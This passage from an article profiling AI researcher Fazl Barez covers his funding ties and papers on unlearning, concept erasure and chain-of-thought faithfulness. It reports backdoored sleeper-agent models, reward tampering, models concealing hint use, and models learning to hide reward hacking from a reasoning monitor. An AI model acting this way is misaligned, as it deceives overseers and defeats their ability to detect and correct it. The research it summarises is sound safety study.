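He is one of many co-authors on two Anthropic-led papers from 2024. *Sleeper Agents* found that if a model has learned to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, standard safety training may fail to remove the behaviour. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* found that models that had learned simple ways of gaming their training, such as flattery, sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. *Sleeper Agents* came out in January 2024, so he must have started work on it before the dates he gives for the consultancy.

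He also has several smaller affiliations. According to his Oxford staff profile, he is an honorary fellow at Edinburgh's School of Informatics and a visiting fellow at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. He is a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, a research affiliate of the Digital Trust Centre in Singapore and a member of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Such positions usually involve collaboration or access rather than a salary.

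### Funders and Martian

Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and NVIDIA support his research, according to the Connected Life Summit. His homepage also lists the Future of Life Institute as a supporter. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI companies use.

Barez also advises Martian, a company that sells model routing software, which sends each request to the AI model best suited to it. Plushcap's *Hiring Announcement*, a summary of the company's post, gives his title as Principal Scientist (Advisory) and says he keeps his Oxford job. At least two of his former mentees, Michael Lan and Philip Quirke, have since joined Martian.

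He leads the company's $1 million interpretability prize, which the Connected Life Summit calls the largest open prize in the field. It includes both grants for promising projects and awards for finished work, with a deadline of 1 February 2026, according to the listing on Effective Altruism's opportunities board. It focuses on how language models write code. Code is a convenient subject because anyone can run a program and check whether it works, so researchers can test their explanations against the results.

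Martian has a commercial interest in interpretability. It told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that routing and interpretability research help each other, and that the incentives at big AI companies work against doing such research properly. The second claim suits Martian, which competes with those companies for attention, and it fits poorly with two of them funding Barez's interpretability research.

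These ties matter because Barez has argued for independent scrutiny of AI developers, first in *AI Systems of Concern* and more recently in *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), which also calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. A week later, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding the testing of their models by outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The doubts about independence also apply to Barez, who takes money from both companies and used to consult for one of them.

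Industry funding doesn't make his results wrong, and some of them, such as those on swapped Python function names and in *Sleeper Agents*, reflect badly on his funders. The funding more likely affects which questions get asked, since companies can choose to support work that helps them improve their models over work that might justify stopping them. The Martian role raises a separate problem, because the person who leads a prize can influence which problems other researchers work on, and this prize's sponsor stands to profit from the answers.

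In his 2023 paper, Barez calls for independent oversight by a public agency that citizens and elected officials can hold to account. No university lab meets that standard, however it is funded, so by that standard Barez couldn't serve as the overseer himself. A lab can still develop tests for such an agency to use, provided that other people can check them. Barez discloses his main funders and his role at Martian on his homepage. But neither the homepage nor the Connected Life profile gives the size of the grants, the projects they pay for or any conditions on publication, and an outsider would need those details to judge how independent he is.

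## What has he found and argued about understanding and changing AI models?

Much of Barez's research since 2024 concerns the practical problems of removing something from a model permanently and telling whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is true. He is mostly sceptical in his papers on both, though he has also worked on possible solutions.

### Relearning removed concepts

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label people, places and organisations in news text, using three passes through the data. They then disabled the neurons that the models seemed to use for place names and retrained the models to see whether the concept returned.

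They scored every neuron by how differently it behaved on place names:

score = | average activation on place names − average activation on other words |

They ranked the neurons by this score, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the damaged model on the same labelling task. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
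|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability to label names, then regained nearly all of it after two epochs of training. The evidence from DistilGPT2 is much weaker. Its score fell only a little when the researchers removed the place-name neurons, but fell by half when they removed the same number of neurons at random. If the ranking had found the neurons that mattered most, targeted removal should have done more damage than random removal.

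In DistilBERT, the concept moved from the end of the network towards the middle. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread out more evenly. The neurons that came to represent the concept had often responded to something similar before. One that originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" after retraining. Lo and colleagues caution that this link between old and new concepts is only a tendency.

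The researchers retrained the models on data with thousands of labelled place names, which taught them the concept again, so the experiment doesn't show that a deleted concept comes back by itself. The models had first learned the task in only three epochs, so recovery within two isn't strikingly fast. They were also very small. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters. The paper gives 1.5 billion for GPT-2, but the number of layers it lists matches the smallest version, which has about 124 million. The study does suggest that deleting neurons gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain a model whose parameters are public.

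### Why removing knowledge may not remove an ability

A year later, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examined whether unlearning could make models safe in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. Their main argument is that a single fact can sit in a fairly specific part of a model, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so there is no one place to delete it from. After unlearning a particular software exploit, a model may retain enough ordinary programming knowledge to reconstruct it, and removing that knowledge too would ruin the model for legitimate work.

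Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Security staff need details of vulnerabilities to fix them, and removing information about a type of vulnerability from a model may stop it from detecting and avoiding that type.

It is also hard to check that unlearning has worked. Many methods mask knowledge instead of deleting it, so a model can fail every question on a topic and still contain the answers. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data restored hazardous knowledge. This is stronger evidence than the place-name study, because the model was not retrained on the removed material. The researchers want evaluators to try to recover the knowledge and to check whether the model can reach the same ability indirectly.

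The paper is a review, so it doesn't measure how often models rebuild a lost ability. Some of its examples are hypothetical, such as a model that finds a less detectable way to make a dangerous substance after unlearning the usual one. But its argument has probably become stronger as models have got better at reasoning, since a model that reasons better needs fewer stored facts to rebuild an ability. Barez and his co-authors still see a role for unlearning, and consider privacy its most workable use because one person's data is specific and identifiable.

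### PISCES: erasing a concept from the parameters

Barez also co-wrote a method for removing concepts more thoroughly. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, call it PISCES. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on text about the unwanted topic, which can change many unrelated parameters. PISCES edits only parameters that encode the concept. It works on the feed-forward layers, which store much of a language model's factual knowledge. Each of these layers produces its output by adding up thousands of vectors (lists of numbers), each multiplied by a neuron's activation. To erase Harry Potter, for example:

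1. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that OpenAI evaluated with Neuron to Graph, breaks each vector down into features.
2. The program works out which words each feature makes more or less likely. It keeps the features whose words are mostly about Harry Potter, and a researcher reviews the selection by hand.
3. For each chosen feature, the program finds the vectors in which it is strong. A vector qualifies if the feature's value there is at least τ · m, where m is the feature's highest value in any vector and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The program leaves all other vectors alone, because every conversion introduces small errors.
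4. In the selected vectors, it changes the feature's value to −μ · m, where μ sets the strength of the edit. The negative sign means that the vector now pushes the model away from the concept.
5. It converts the features back into a vector, which replaces the original.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two fairly small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They asked 50 questions about each concept and others about related topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They then retrained the edited models on text about the concept, leaving out any passage that contained the answers. For comparison, they used two methods that fine-tune the model (RMU and ELM) and two that edit facts (MEMIT and AlphaEdit). The figures are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy.

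| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: related topics | Gemma: concept after retraining | Llama: concept | Llama: related topics | Llama: concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |

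PISCES erased the concepts only slightly better than the runner-up on each model, and the difference is well within the margin of error. It had a clearer advantage after retraining, when less of the erased concept came back. On Gemma, it also did less damage to related knowledge. MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did on Gemma, but it cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 40%.

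Even with PISCES, retraining restored accuracy to about half its original level in Gemma and two-thirds in Llama. Since the retraining text didn't contain the answers, much of that knowledge was probably still in the model.

PISCES can erase only what the sparse autoencoder has captured as a feature, and it does not edit the attention heads, another part of the network that seems to store some knowledge. It worked best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well on uranium, for which the researchers found no clear features. This is a weakness for safety, since uranium is the only one of the four topics with an obvious link to weapons.

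*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared PISCES with RMU and CRISP, a newer method that also uses sparse autoencoders, on eight concepts. Gemma's accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.5% after PISCES, 8.2% after RMU and 2.5% after CRISP. Llama's was about 5% after each method. These scores don't measure whether a model can work out the forgotten material from the information it retains, so the objection about capabilities remains unresolved for PISCES.

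### Chain of thought as an explanation

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It often improves the answer, but in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is misleading as a record of how the model got there. They call a chain of thought faithful only if the answer depends on the written steps and the steps include everything important that led to the answer.

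They rely on other groups' experiments. In one, researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and only gave reasons for the answer they had chosen.

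*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, reports a similar experiment on how often models acknowledged hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Researchers have also compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with its internal computations. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. It gave this description after answering, so the example is less direct evidence about chains of thought than the hint experiment.

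Barez and colleagues suggest that the cause is partly the design of transformers, which process information along many paths at once, while a written argument has to follow one. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the root. Deleting one of these steps from its reasoning may leave the answer unchanged. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mostly from small models.

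They also surveyed 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought to see how many treat it as a way to interpret a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey for a revised version of the paper in November 2026, this time counting only papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful.

| Field | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 244 of 1,000 (24%) | 217 of 1,000 (22%) |
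| Medicine | 16 of 42 (38%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Autonomous systems | 17 of 27 (63%) | 14 of 37 (38%) |
| Law (with finance in 2026) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The overall figure stayed about the same under the stricter definition, but the figure for autonomous systems fell sharply, and the figures for single fields rest on a few dozen papers at most. In the new survey, GPT-4o classified the papers from selected excerpts. The newest papers date from June 2025, so the survey is a poor guide to current practice. Only 3.1% of the papers relied on chain of thought for safety, for example to detect deception.

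Other researchers replied that written reasoning can help people catch a misbehaving model even if it isn't a full explanation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR considers consistent faithfulness "a very high bar" that most safety work may not need. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that take memory or planning. If a model can't plan something harmful without writing down the steps, a monitor can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI labs, also describes such monitoring as a fragile opportunity for safety.

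*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the hint experiments more directly, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The Anthropic researchers had also limited their conclusion to settings like theirs, where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning to do the task.

In an OpenAI experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, a monitor that read models' reasoning could detect reward hacking. But when the researchers used the monitor's results in training, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Monitoring is therefore most trustworthy when developers don't use the monitor's results to train the models.

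Researchers increasingly treat faithfulness and monitorability separately. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines faithfulness as an accurate description of the model's internal computation. Monitorability is whether an outside monitor can recover a specific property of the model's behaviour from the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one isn't enough to establish the other.

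Barez has moved in the same direction. The 2025 version recommended keeping chain of thought for its "communicative benefits", and the 2026 version adds monitoring as another reason. It also acknowledges that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, that on hard tasks the written steps may be a real part of the computation, and that a faithful explanation can leave out causally unimportant details. It discusses judging faithfulness task by task instead of assuming it is always absent. The unchanged title is now stronger than the paper's argument that a chain of thought isn't a sufficient explanation without further checks.

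### What should count as evidence

Barez writes in his Future of Life Institute profile that good test results aren't enough because a system that does well on tests may still behave unsafely in a new situation. He is most concerned about systems that pursue unintended goals, conceal their actions or exceed their authority in ways that prevent people from intervening.

He considers a plausible explanation of a model's behaviour "only a first step". Researchers must then intervene in the model to check that they have found the real cause, and show that the explanation remains useful beyond the examples they began with. He also repeats his call for independent scrutiny of AI, adding that policymakers and the public should be able to assess the evidence.

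Two position papers from May 2026 develop these standards. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), with Barez as sixth of seven authors, argue that claims about a model's internal workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. A researcher might find a neuron that seems to respond to doctors and conclude that the model is biased. But if every doctor in the data was a man, the neuron may respond to men instead, and only examples that separate being a doctor from being a man can settle the question.

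Lee and colleagues also criticise sparse autoencoders on these grounds. In one case, a feature found in chat data and linked to refusing requests didn't carry over to ordinary web text. PISCES depends on features of this kind, so the criticism applies to Barez's own work too.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well it tests whether the action works. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, because in one benchmark simple prompting or fine-tuning often controlled a model's behaviour better than those methods did. PISCES does fairly well by this standard, since it was compared with fine-tuning methods and its side effects were measured.

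The obvious objection is that nobody can predict which basic discoveries will become useful. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research and agree that not every paper needs an immediate use. This concession makes their standard easier to accept but also weaker, because reviewers have no clear reason to reject an impractical paper.

### The model auditing project

Barez is trying to apply these ideas in a project funded by the Foresight Institute in 2026. He plans to build an AI agent that lets experts in safety-critical fields question a model without needing to know how neural networks work. An expert would talk to the agent to check which internal computations led to an answer, and the system would correct errors with as few side effects as possible.

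*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda dated 8 January, sets out the plan. Its motto is "Interpretability without human empowerment is incomplete," and it has eight research questions, starting with how to turn an expert's query into a testable hypothesis about the model.

The project depends on several things that Barez's own papers have found difficult. The agent's explanations would have to be faithful as well as fluent, and its corrections would have to avoid side effects like those in CounterFact+ and persist through later training. The experts it is meant for would struggle to notice a convincing but false explanation, so the system would need to test each explanation by intervening in the model before presenting it.
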